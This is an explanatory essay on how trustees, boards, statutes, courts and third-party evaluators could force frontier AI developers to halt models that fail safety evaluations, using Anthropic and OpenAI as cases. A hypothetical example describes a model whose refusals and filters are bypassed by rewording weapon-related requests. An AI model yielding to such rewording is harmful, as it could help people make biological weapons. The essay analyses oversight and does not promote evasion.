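# How outside parties can make AI developers act on failed safety evaluations

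## What should follow a failed evaluation, and why a promise to stop is hard to keep

Frontier models are the most capable general AI models of their time. California and New York law defines them by the computing power used to train them, with a threshold of 10^26 operations. The companies that build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, test new models for dangerous abilities and behaviour. Many also publish a safety framework, which explains what risks the company tests for and how it will respond to the results. In some of these frameworks, the company promises to hold back a model that fails. Until recently, the company alone decided whether to keep that promise. Lawmakers, researchers and some of the companies have since proposed or set up ways for outsiders to influence that decision: trustees who choose directors, independent testers, statutes, protection for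 whistleblowers, liability and insurance.

### Evaluations, thresholds and failure

A safety evaluation tests whether a model has dangerous abilities, behaves dangerously, or has safeguards that work. Tests of ability are much like exams and laboratory exercises. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, quotes OpenAI's descriptions of several tests the company used on GPT-6.2 Astra, its flagship model, released in November 2026. In one, the model had to predict which hypotheses an experiment would support, using 21 unpublished results from seven academics. In another, it carried out a simulated laboratory procedure that included modifying the DNA of three harmless organisms. Tests of behaviour look for things like deception, which Anthropic lists among the targets of its red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave).

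Tests of safeguards often count how often a model refuses. SecureBio, which tests models for biological risk, has a set of 542 prompts written by specialists. They range from ordinary biology that a model ought to answer to topics that SecureBio thinks should be off limits. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) explains that the same model can respond differently to the same prompt on different days. A model that passes at launch may therefore fail later.

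A threshold is a level of ability at which the developer thinks stronger safeguards become necessary. The first threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's safety framework, covers models that can significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, make and use chemical or biological weapons capable of catastrophic damage. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* has two thresholds, "High" and "Critical". OpenAI may not release a model that reaches "High" until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. For a model that reaches "Critical", safeguards must do so even during development.

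A model fails an evaluation when the results show that it has crossed a threshold without the safeguards required there. Suppose testers find that a finished model can guide a biology graduate through weapon-making steps that used to require an experienced specialist, and that rewording the request gets past the model's refusals and filters. That model fails, but it would have passed if its filters had held, even though it had crossed the threshold. A model with weak filters would also pass if it had nothing dangerous to reveal. The example is plausible, since Anthropic has said that it blocked scientists who used its Claude models "in ways that could support biological weapons development", according to CBS News' *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons*.

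Real results are rarely this clear. OpenAI's Critical threshold for hacking covers a model that can, without human help, find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems, or can plan and carry out new kinds of attack from a general instruction. In August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra, then an upcoming model, could do this, and it tightened its controls on that basis. Anthropic gave up prespecified tests in 2024, partly because its best tests change so often, and now asks for an argument that the risk is low. That is reasonable as science, but it means that somebody has to judge whether a model has failed.

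### The possible consequences

A developer can respond to a failed evaluation in at least six ways, here in rough order of severity.

1. It adds safeguards and carries on. SecureBio found that an early variant of GPT-6.2 Astra, with the outer biological filters switched off, rarely refused requests on one test. OpenAI then supplied a variant that refused all of them, as SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) recounts. The model came out 22 days after SecureBio first got access. (This was a near miss more than a failure, since variants with the full set of filters refused throughout.)
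2. It delays release. On 30 November 2026 Anthropic put off a new model by six weeks because its safeguards were not good enough, and left open a longer delay, according to CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026).
3. It restricts release to chosen users. Anthropic gave Claude Mythos Preview to a group of partners for defensive security work, and then to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software.
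4. It withdraws a model already on sale, which takes away something customers have built on.
5. It stops using the model internally. Developers use their own models for research and coding, so this slows work on the next one. In August 2026 OpenAI paused all internal activities with Astra that did not yet meet its stricter security controls.
6. It stops training. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning, a stage of training by trial and reward, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It also kept its largest planned run on hold. The new security requirements brought "great cost and delays to frontier research", by the account in OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

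A halt is any stop to training, internal use, release or continued sale. The order above is only rough because the length of a halt also matters. A two-week halt to training may cost a company less than a year-long halt to sales.

Few developers have promised much about the most severe responses to a failed evaluation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) graded 12 developers on whether they had a policy of putting development on hold when safeguards fall short. The best four scored 50%, and the other eight scored 25% or less. xAI wrote that it "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system" if the risks were "material and unjustifiable", which leaves the company a lot of discretion. Meta clearly promised to stop, but only for models that would "uniquely enable" a threat. OpenAI promised to halt development at its Critical level but did not address withdrawal.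 Anthropic promised to pause the training of more capable models but dropped that commitment in February 2026.

### The commitment problem

When a company makes such a promise, the model in question does not exist yet. The promise requires nothing of the company that year, and it may well help with recruits, customers and regulators. The company then spends heavily on training. By the time the bad result comes in, the model is ready to sell and rivals may be weeks behind. The company already has whatever it gained by promising, and only the burden of keeping its word remains. So even a developer that was sincere has the most reason to break its promise on the first day it applies. It can do so without admitting it, by deciding that the threshold was not quite crossed or that the filters are good enough.

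Two classic economics papers explain why sincerity is not much of a remedy. Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, argued that a person who would rather not carry out a threat or promise when the time comes can gain by giving up freedom of choice in advance, for example through a contract that a court will enforce. Schelling described a corporation's right to be sued as "the power to make a promise", because a company that nobody can sue will have trouble borrowing money or signing contracts. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government that picks the best policy at every moment can end up worse off than one that follows a fixed rule. In one of their examples, the government wants nobody to build on a flood plain and would rather not pay for levees. People build there anyway, because they expect the government to protect the houses once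 they are built. Economists call this time inconsistency, meaning that the best plan made in advance is no longer the best choice later. Kydland and Prescott point out that this happens even to a government that takes the whole future into account. The parallel with AI is loose in one respect, because a developer with a finished model is tempted whether or not anybody foresaw the temptation. The same remedy still applies, which is to settle the later choice in advance, in a way the tempted party cannot undo.

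*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that companies "cannot credibly promise to maintain safety standards without external enforcement mechanisms". OpenAI's pause in August 2026 and Anthropic's delay that November are some evidence against so absolute a claim, since both were expensive and both companies announced them as their own decisions. But these halts were for weeks, and each company could choose when to end its own. They are little evidence of what a developer would do if the repair took a year while a rival went on selling. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, seems to recognize this. In the essay that announced the delay, he wrote that keeping control of a model depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold it back, and, as CyberScoop reports, he suggested that Anthropic would not stand by while competitors passed it.

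### When outside enforcement deters

If willingness may run out, the next thing to ask is how much pressure from outside would be enough. Becker (1968), in *Crime and punishment*, separated the chance that an offence comes to light, the chance of a conviction, and the size of the punishment. The same division works here, with four quantities:

- G is the gain from going ahead instead of halting. It includes earlier revenue, position against rivals and the use of the model in the company's own research.
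- d is the chance that outsiders learn of the failure.
- e is the chance that an authority acts once it knows.
- L is the loss the authority can impose, whether through a fine, damages or an order to take the model off the market.

A developer that goes ahead collects G. It loses L only if outsiders find out and an authority then acts, so its expected loss is d × e × L. Outside enforcement alone therefore deters only if

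d × e × L ≥ G

As a hypothetical example, if going ahead is worth $1 billion, outsiders learn of half of all failures, and the authority acts on 40% of those it knows about, then d × e is 0.2 and L has to be at least $5 billion. If outsiders learn of only one failure in ten, L has to be at least $25 billion. No penalty is large enough if d or e is zero, and where a statute caps the fine, L may never reach the required amount.

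The word "alone" matters because conscience, reputation and the fear of causing a disaster also influence a developer, so it may halt even when the condition does not hold. The condition also assumes that a company cares only about average outcomes. A company that especially fears large losses will need less deterrence.

In the usual economic analysis, such as Polinsky and Shavell (2008), *Law, Public Enforcement of*, the standard fine is the harm divided by the chance of detection, and a firm whose gain exceeds the harm may pay and proceed. The condition above compares the penalty with the gain instead, because a required halt is supposed to hold for very profitable models too. Two of the paper's other points apply here directly, and the first concerns mistakes. Suppose the authority notices violators and developers that halted equally often, and acts against 40% of the violators it notices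 but also, by mistake, against 10% of the others it notices. Halting then protects a developer less, and only the 30-point difference deters violations. In the first example, L would have to rise from $5 billion to about $6.7 billion.

They also point out that the law can penalise either a chemical spill or the storage of chemicals in a substandard tank. Because most substandard tanks never burst, a penalty for the storage can be smaller than one for a spill and deter just as well, which helps when the firm could not pay for a disaster. Releasing a model after a failed evaluation is similar to using the substandard tank, and an authority that knows the result can act before anyone is hurt.

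Of the four quantities, e is the easiest to overestimate, because it depends on people who could lose something by acting. A regulator who orders a popular model off the market can expect angry customers and a lawsuit. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) describes a similar problem between countries that have agreed to pause AI development. When one country catches the other cheating, it can respond by restarting its own programme, but this costs money and raises the risk of catastrophe. The threat to restart is credible only if the strategic benefit outweighs both drawbacks. With the paper's illustrative numbers, the benefit is 1.2 and the combined drawbacks are 0.8, so the country would restart. If the chance of catastrophe in a two-sided race rises from 40% to 60%, the benefit falls to 0.8 and the drawbacks rise to 1.0. The country would then not restart, and a cheat could work this out.

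Vague rules make a promise to stop harder to keep. Schelling observed that when the limits of an offence are vague, both the punisher and the offender will want to avoid the penalty when the time comes. AI thresholds that rest on expert judgement make it easy for them to do so.

### Four questions for any arrangement

An arrangement is external, in the sense that matters here, if management alone cannot revoke it. Location has nothing to do with it. A trustee who meets in the company's own offices may be external, and a famous outside adviser whom the chief executive can dismiss is not. Four questions bring out the differences between one device and another:

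1. Who decides that a model has failed?
2. Who can order the halt?
3. What does disobedience cost?
4. Who can cancel the arrangement?

The answers help determine whether the condition holds. If the developer alone decides what counts as failure, outsiders may never hear of one, and d is small. Who can order a halt largely determines e, and L is what the developer loses by disobeying. The power to cancel matters because a developer facing a large G will look for ways to leave the arrangement as well as ways around the test.

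Anthropic's policy, in the version of July 2026, makes a useful trial case. Anthropic calls it a "voluntary framework". The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, a member of staff, decide whether the risk assessment is adequate and what follows for development and release. The board of directors and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body of trustees without a financial stake that elects a majority of the board, must also approve if the case for going ahead leans heavily on the marginal risk argument, which is that rivals' models already impose much of the same risk. Employees can report breaches, and Anthropic undertakes to investigate and correct them, but the policy sets no penalty for the company. (For SB 53, California's frontier AI law, Anthropic keeps a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework.)

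Anthropic's management cannot cancel or rewrite the policy by itself. The chief executive and the officer propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. In most cases, though, management can decide by itself that a particular model may go ahead. Anthropic has also revised the policy eight times since September 2023, including five times between February and July 2026, so the board has not been a great obstacle to rewriting it.

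## The case for trustees and independent directors

Even when Anthropic's management clears a model by itself, the board can overrule or dismiss the chief executive, so a lot depends on who elects the directors. In most companies shareholders elect them, and shareholders lose money while a product stays off the market. Anthropic and OpenAI have each let a body with a duty to a public purpose choose some or all of the company's directors.

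### The designers' argument

In *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Morley, Berger and Simmerman (2023) explain the reasoning behind the trust, which they helped design as Anthropic's outside lawyers. The founders expected AI to become immensely powerful and saw that the laws and norms that constrain other powerful technologies did not yet constrain AI companies. But they believed that Anthropic could lead on safety only if it led commercially, which meant raising a great deal of money from investors, who normally expect votes in return.

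The founders first registered Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors must by law balance profit against a stated public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. The directors can therefore legally give up profit for safety, but that is of little use if investors can replace them at the next annual meeting, so the founders added the trust. Its trustees elect a majority of the board and hold no equity in the company, as Anthropic (2026) repeated when it announced that Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the Federal Reserve, would join them. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* describes the aim as giving directors the right incentives at "key junctures", when the company's decisions may have consequences far beyond Anthropic.

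A failed evaluation could be one of those junctures. If the repair takes nine months, investors would lose that much revenue and perhaps some customers for good, and a director who votes for the delay may lose her seat if those investors control it. She is safer if the trustees control it, because the delay costs them nothing. In the condition d × e × L ≥ G, the trust mainly lowers G, since the people with the final say collect little of the gain from going ahead.

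The arrangement also helps when test results are ambiguous, as they often are. A board can hold a product back simply because it is worried, whereas a regulator who orders a halt may have to prove in court that the company broke a rule.

### Who elects Anthropic's directors

Anthropic first sold shares to the public in November 2026 and announced on the 20th that the sale had closed (Anthropic, 2026). Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document a company files with US regulators before such a sale, describes five classes of stock.

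| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust | Elects and removes a majority of the directors | None |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders | 50.1% of the general shareholder vote, which elects the other directors | None |
| A | The public, the co-founders and others | The remaining 49.9% of the general vote | Yes |
| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, except where the law requires a vote | Yes |
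| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Certain limited matters only | None |

*Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026), an account of the final prospectus, reports that the trust elects four of Anthropic's seven directors. One of those four appointments needs a further approval. The trust has places for five trustees, who serve renewable one-year terms and choose new trustees by majority vote. Anthropic picked the first trustees. Morley and colleagues compare the arrangement to the board of a nonprofit hospital, whose members also choose their own successors.

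The founders control the other three seats through the single Class F share. If no majority of them agrees on how to vote it, the share follows the split among Class A votes (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). The share disappears once the holding company has had fewer than three founders in it for 90 days. The trust's share has no expiry date, so the founders' share will probably disappear first. After that, the directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which make it harder for shareholders to replace a board quickly.

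Outside investors have very little say. After the sale, Amazon owned 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, all in non-voting stock. This part of the design works as the founders intended. An investor who objects to a halt can sell shares or complain, but cannot win a general shareholder vote without the founders' support.

Management keeps some influence over the trust. Trustees must give the board's nominating and governance committee advance notice of new appointments. Nasdaq normally requires independent directors on such a committee but exempts companies that a single holder controls. Anthropic qualifies because of the trust's power over the board. KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?* reports that Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. She is a co-founder and the chief executive's sister.

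The board also has a safety and risk committee. In October 2026 its members were Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official. The trust chose both as directors. The committee is a natural place to bring a failed evaluation, but it has no role in Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), which sets out the release procedure.

The trustees also get advance notice of certain corporate actions, which gives them time to act through their directors. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a LessWrong post, gives two examples from the company's charter as it stood before the share sale: handing over a sufficiently capable model and transferring a majority of the shares. An ordinary product release is not one of the examples.

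### How the trust can be overruled

When Anthropic set up the trust, there were three ways to make important changes to it. The trustees and the stockholders could agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the power to elect a majority of the board, which it has had since February 2026. Finally, a large enough supermajority of stockholders could make a change without the trustees' consent. The lawyers called this last route a "failsafe" against the trustees, and the required supermajority was to grow over time.

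The share sale changed who can use that power. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as letting the founders overrule the trust if the employees side with them. Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) is consistent with this reading, reporting a plan to give employees tie-breaking votes on some corporate issues.

A failsafe has some merit, because five people who choose their own successors could become captured, negligent or wrong, and nobody outside the trust could vote them out. Requiring both founders and employees to agree before the trust is revoked also protects a halt better than leaving the decision to investors. However, the founders include the chief executive, who would usually have approved the release in dispute. The trust still counts as external because management cannot revoke it without the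 employees, but their shares and jobs may also depend on the release.

### What happens after a failed evaluation

Suppose the model that failed in the earlier biology example were Anthropic's. Under the July 2026 version of Anthropic's RSP, staff experts assess the danger and write a draft Risk Report, the company's periodic account of the risks from its models. Colleagues look for weaknesses in the draft, which then goes to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer for a decision. Once they approve the report, they must promptly send it, their decision and the internal criticism to the board and the trust.

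The trustees therefore hear about the decision after management has made it, possibly quite late. Risk Reports come out every three to six months, not with each new model. When Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model between reports, it must publish a separate analysis of that model's risks, but the policy does not require management to send it to the trustees first. Anthropic also promises to brief the trust regularly on evaluations and safeguards, but does not promise a briefing before each release. A conscientious management would probably tell the trustees about a result this serious straight away, but the policy does not require it to.

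As an exception, the board and the trust must approve the Risk Report when the marginal risk argument about rivals' models plays "a major role" in a decision. This approval is the closest thing the trust has to a veto. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German-language version of a Wall Street Journal article, states more broadly that the trust can stop company decisions, but under the RSP that is true only in this case.

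Management also has some control over when the case arises. The Responsible Scaling Officer decides how to interpret the policy, which presumably includes deciding whether an argument played a major role. An executive who wanted to avoid a vote could justify the decision by claiming that the filters are good enough. The trustees could challenge that claim afterwards, since Anthropic has committed to acknowledging in its Risk Reports when a model poses a significant risk in absolute terms, whatever rivals are doing.

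Since April 2026 the trust has also been able to demand an external review of a Risk Report, according to Anthropic's version history of the policy (2026). The trustees must approve the reviewers, who comment on the company's evidence and reasoning. Reviewers receive the report within a week after the board and trust do, and Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days. The company does not have to delay the model's release in the meantime, so even if the trustees request a review on the day they learn of a failure, it may finish after the release. Anthropic plans to work towards having reviews finished before the board and trust see the report, which would make the reviews far more useful for getting the company to act on a failed evaluation.

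If the trustees remain unhappy, they have to work through the directors, because they cannot themselves order anyone to keep a model off the market. Delaware law puts the board in charge of the company's business, so a majority of directors can order a halt regardless of what is in the RSP. If the trust's directors refuse, the trustees can remove them and elect others, but finding new directors takes time.

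### Who can go to court

In Delaware, only shareholders may sue a public benefit corporation's directors for failing to balance profit against its stated public purpose. They must together own at least 2% of the shares or, if the company is listed on a national stock exchange, at least $2 million worth if that is less. The provision gives no right to sue to the rest of the public, including people a dangerous model might harm, or to the state's attorney general.

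The stock exchange listing made a big difference to who could meet the shareholding requirement. Anthropic was worth roughly $1.5 trillion when it went public, so a 2% stake was worth about $30 billion. At the closing price of $88.91 on 20 November, about 22,500 shares would meet the $2 million requirement. A charity or a rich individual worried about AI risk could buy that many.

Winning such a case would be much harder than getting it into court. Directors satisfy the law if their decision is informed, disinterested, and one that some person of ordinary, sound judgement would approve. When experts disagree about whether a model has failed, a court would rarely find that releasing it fell below this standard. The same standard protects directors if an investor sues over the cost of a halt. Public benefit law therefore helps a board that wants to halt a release, but puts little pressure on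 other boards to do so.

Shareholders can also enforce the trust. Under the 2023 design, the company could sue the trustees, and so could groups of stockholders who had held enough of the company for long enough. In principle, they could use such a suit to make timid trustees protect the public, but the company and its long-term owners are among the parties most likely to regret a halt.

### What happened at OpenAI

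OpenAI's board in 2023 had more formal power than Anthropic's trust has now. OpenAI was a nonprofit that controlled a business, and the investors in the business had no votes. On 17 November 2023, four of the nonprofit's six directors dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with them. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees signed a letter threatening to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor, which had offered them jobs. Many of the signers also stood to make money from a planned sale of employee shares. Altman returned after five days, and three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

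The dismissal did not test how a board would act on a failed evaluation. OpenAI commissioned a review from a law firm and announced in 2024 that concerns about product safety had not prompted the decision. The directors also gave the staff very little explanation, and a board with an alarming test result to show might have kept more of them on its side. But the episode shows that employees can defeat a board acting within its legal rights, because a developer without its researchers is worth very little. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a post from the website AI Lab Watch, uses the episode to warn against assuming that formal power in an AI company matches actual power. The precedent suggests that Anthropic's founders could win the employee support they need to overrule the trust.

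In October 2025, OpenAI's business became a public benefit corporation. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, kept about 26% of the shares and the right to appoint and remove the directors of the business. The attorneys general of Delaware, where OpenAI is incorporated, and California, where it is based, supervise charities and could have tried to block the change. They allowed it on several conditions. One condition was that the directors of the business must consider only OpenAI's mission, and not shareholders' financial interests, when they deal with safety and security. This is stricter than the balancing that Delaware requires of Anthropic's directors.

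The conditions also cover failed evaluations. The OpenAI foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require more safeguards or halt a release, even when the model is within the company's own risk thresholds. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, may attend the business's board meetings but may not be a director of the business. Anthropic's trustees have no comparable power and would have to persuade or replace directors to get safeguards added or a release halted.

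OpenAI's committee also has weaknesses. When the reorganisation took effect, Altman and every other director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the board of the business, so nearly everyone supervising the business was also running it. The foundation also has a large financial stake in the business, so a halt that reduced its value would leave less money for the foundation's charitable work. Anthropic's trustees, by contrast, would personally lose nothing from a halt, and their trust has no claim on the profits.

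The two companies also differ in who can loosen the rules. Anthropic's founders and employees can together overrule the trust, but OpenAI would have to go back to the attorneys general. Fortune (2026) quotes an observer who would not be surprised if OpenAI did so should its structure make it hard to go public. An attorney general could refuse, which makes this protection more external than anything Anthropic has. The same article describes a paper that argues Anthropic's structure is better overall but has not resolved the tension between mission and money. OpenAI's committee has stronger powers to order a halt after a failed evaluation, although Anthropic's trustees have better incentives.

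### Would the trustees act?

Secrecy has been the longest-running complaint about Anthropic's trust. The AI Lab Watch post argued that stockholders could apparently overrule, change or abolish the trust on terms that Anthropic had not published. As of 7 October 2026, neither the trust agreement nor a separate voting agreement was public. The voting agreement, loops thought, might bind the trustees to choose directors in certain ways. If it did, for example by requiring directors whom the founders liked, the trust would be much weaker than it looks. The share sale has partly answered the complaint. A prospectus now gives the voting rights of each class of shares, and Anthropic has a strong reason to describe them accurately because investors can sue over a material falsehood in a prospectus. But the trust agreement is still just as important, because loops found no way in the charter at the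 time for other shareholders to override the trust, and concluded that any such mechanism must be in the trust agreement.

Slow appointments have already weakened the trust. According to the business ethics professor Ewan Kingston, the trust's appointees became a majority of the board on 14 April 2026, when Narasimhan joined. Another appointee, Jay Kreps, resigned in May, and the trustees had not replaced him by 7 October. That left three directors chosen by the trust and three by other shareholders, and the charter at the time let the chief executive, Dario Amodei, break a tie unless he had a conflict of interest. For more than four months, the trust's directors could not have outvoted the rest of the board to impose a halt if Amodei opposed it.

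The trustees could have filled the empty board seat at any time, but if they waited for a serious dispute to give them a reason to hurry, they might have only a few weeks. GPT-6.2 Astra, for example, came out 22 days after SecureBio first got access to it, and finding a director for one of the world's most valuable companies that quickly would be hard. The trust itself also had a vacancy when Anthropic filed the final prospectus. Four trustees can still act, but they can also split two against two. A rule that let the remaining trust-appointed directors cast the missing director's vote would solve most of the problem on the board.

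The trustees may also know too little about AI. Besides Bernanke, they are Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health organisation, Richard Fontaine, who runs a national security think tank, and the Harvard physicist Christopher Stubbs. *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust* (Kahn, 2026) reported Stubbs's appointment in October. Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks like a good governance body but doubts that it is an AI safety body. That seems fair, but the lack of AI expertise may be less damaging than it sounds, because trustees can ask for an external review. Outside reviewers can't as easily supply the nerve to delay a product worth billions of dollars, but Bernanke has at least made unpopular decisions under pressure, having run the Federal Reserve through the 2008 financial crisis.

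Access to information is a bigger problem. The trustees have a broad right to request whatever information they reasonably need, and the company must generally provide it. The company may refuse, for instance, to protect confidential customer information or when the effort would be clearly excessive. But the right to request information is useful mainly when trustees already suspect a problem. Helen Toner, one of the OpenAI directors who dismissed Altman, later said that the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter.

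Anthropic's trustees are somewhat better placed. They get regular briefings, and at least 200 employees must receive each Risk Report without redactions, so management would struggle to hide a bad result from everyone. Yet employees' reports of suspected RSP violations go to the Responsible Scaling Officer, another executive or, in some cases, a director, and the policy does not name the trust as a recipient. Adding it would take little effort and would give the trustees a source of information that does not depend on the executives they are supposed to check. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026) ends with a commentary from the trust, so the trustees can speak publicly, but an annual report is poorly suited to warning about a model due out the next week.

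The most serious doubt is about incentives, because even trustees without shares have to care whether the company survives. Anthropic has contractual commitments of about $70.7 billion, mostly for computing power, falling due in the twelve months after September 2026. A long halt would cut revenue while those payments were still due. It could also put funding at risk, since *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Google can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. Google has no vote, but those terms may give it enough influence without one.

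Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sale, so it can afford a short halt. It announced its six-week delay only ten days after the sale closed. A year-long halt would be much harder to afford. Trustees who share the founders' belief that Anthropic must succeed commercially to lead on safety could sincerely conclude that a ruinous halt would leave the field to less careful companies. They would then let the model go ahead for the sake of the trust's mission.

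## The case for giving outside evaluators a say over release

Trustees who want Anthropic to succeed may find it hard to block the release of one of its models. Third-party evaluators, outside organisations that test a developer's models or review its case that they are safe, have less at stake. Examples include SecureBio and METR, a nonprofit that also assesses how well developers manage risk. The argument for giving such organisations a say over release starts from the idea that nobody should judge their own work.

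### Why the verdict needs consequences

A developer's interest in its own evaluation results matters most when the result is close. In August 2026 Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". That factor matters because Anthropic's RSP treats a doubled pace of AI progress, if automation plausibly explains much of it, as a sign that a threshold may have been crossed. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that Anthropic was less sure in the private version of the same report, where its central estimate was just below two and it thought a figure above two was plausible. METR, which read the private version, calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public sentence wasn't false, and Anthropic thought its estimate was more likely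 too high than too low. But the public learned how close the result was only because an outsider had seen the private report.

An accurate evaluation does little by itself if the developer can ignore the result. In the condition d × e × L ≥ G, an evaluator who can report a failure raises d, the chance that outsiders learn of it. In the earlier $1 billion example, raising d from 50% to 90% would cut the penalty needed from $5 billion to about $2.8 billion. But if no authority ever acts on the evaluator's findings, e is zero, and better detection only embarrasses the developer.

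Making release depend on the evaluator's approval avoids this problem. A regulator has to act to stop a product already on sale, but an evaluator whose approval is required can keep a model off the market by not signing. Today, a model can be released unless someone acts to stop it.

Anthropic accepts much of this case in principle. In its Responsible Scaling Policy, it writes that the best way to implement its safety recommendations across the industry is probably for third parties to decide which developers must argue that their systems are safe, and whether those arguments are adequate. Anthropic has not given any third party that power over its own models.

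### Five degrees of power

If an outside team tests the model from the earlier biology example and finds that a reworded request gets past the model's filters, the team's options depend on how much power it has.

| Power | What the team can do | Present example |
|---|---|---|
| Testing by invitation | Give the developer its results | Government testing institutes in the UK and US |
| Private comment | Criticise the developer's reasoning to its executives | Outside experts who comment on Anthropic's draft Risk Reports |
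| Published disagreement | Tell the public that the developer is wrong | METR's reviews of Anthropic's Risk Reports |
| Certification | Withhold a certificate that the product needs before sale | Many medical devices in the EU, but no frontier models |
| Veto | Forbid the release on its own judgement | None for frontier models |

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation are government bodies, but they test frontier models under voluntary agreements that do not let them block a release. In 2024 the US center, then called the US AI Safety Institute, signed agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI that gave it access to major new models before and after release. The two bodies have published some of their results, including a joint report on an upgraded version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which they published about a month after the model's release.

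Private comment can be useful because it can arrive before the decision. Anthropic usually asks trusted outside experts for feedback on a draft Risk Report, and sends any feedback it has received to the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer along with the draft. A good criticism at that stage might change their minds without embarrassing anyone, but if it doesn't, the public may never hear of the criticism.

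Publishing evaluation results works when someone who matters to the developer reads them and cares. The post *toward a better evaluations ecosystem* gives the example of Euro NCAP, which has published crash-test ratings for new cars since 1997. Testing is voluntary, but manufacturers take part because good ratings matter to them. The example is encouraging, but car buyers worry about being in a crash themselves, while a company that buys a coding assistant bears almost none of the risk that someone else will use the same model to make a weapon. Customers may therefore punish a bad safety rating much less for an AI model than for a car.

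Certification does not depend on customers. Before selling many kinds of medical device in the EU, a manufacturer needs a certificate from a "notified body", often a private company that a national authority has approved. The certifier checks the device against legal requirements, so the manufacturer knows roughly what it has to show. An AI evaluator with a veto could block a release on judgement alone. That would suit ambiguous results better but leave more room for mistakes and grudges.

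No third-party evaluator appears to hold a veto over the release of a frontier model today. Anthropic's management can usually release a model even if reviewers object, and OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee, which can halt a release, is part of OpenAI's own foundation.

### What evaluators may see and publish

Anthropic has promised a full external review in one situation without anyone having to request it. The review is required when a Risk Report covers a "highly capable" model and the public version leaves out so much that readers could not meaningfully judge its conclusions. A model counts as highly capable if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the RSP's threshold for automating AI research. Whether outsiders must review Anthropic's work therefore depends partly on Anthropic's own assessment of the model.

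Anthropic and METR have already disagreed about a judgement of this kind. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had crossed the company's early warning threshold. If the two disagreed in the same way about whether a model was highly capable, Anthropic's view would determine whether a review was compulsory, though the trustees could still request one.

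Anthropic, which calls external review an experiment, gives reviewers fairly generous terms for a full review. They see everything in the report except what Anthropic must withhold to obey the law or protect its legal rights. Anthropic may split the report among several reviewers, as long as every part goes to at least one of them. Reviewers assess the company's reasoning, recommend ways to reduce the risk, and comment on whether the redactions in the public version are justified. They may not publish confidential details such as a model's architecture, cost or size, but they may criticise Anthropic's conduct during the review.

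Embedded evaluators have access like an employee's, so they can watch a model develop during training, follow the decisions about its release and talk to the people who make them. Dario Amodei committed Anthropic to using them in September 2026. The same month, Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) announced that Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, would test models and their safeguards. METR's team had started by 15 October, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic was also working with SecureBio and in early talks with Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

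The METR team consists of six people with equipment and workspace from Anthropic. They can publish their conclusions without Anthropic's permission (Boero, *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, 2026). However, Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026), which is a large exception.

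METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) came out three weeks later. Anthropic could remove any non-public information from it. In return, METR could tell readers when Anthropic had done so and whether important findings rested on the missing material. METR freely published its broadest conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative because, it said, the material could help other developers move faster. That concern is legitimate, particularly for anyone who wants the race to slow down, but the removals leave outsiders to take METR's conclusions largely on trust. METR added that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations, which makes it harder for outsiders to tell whether the evaluators chose the right one.

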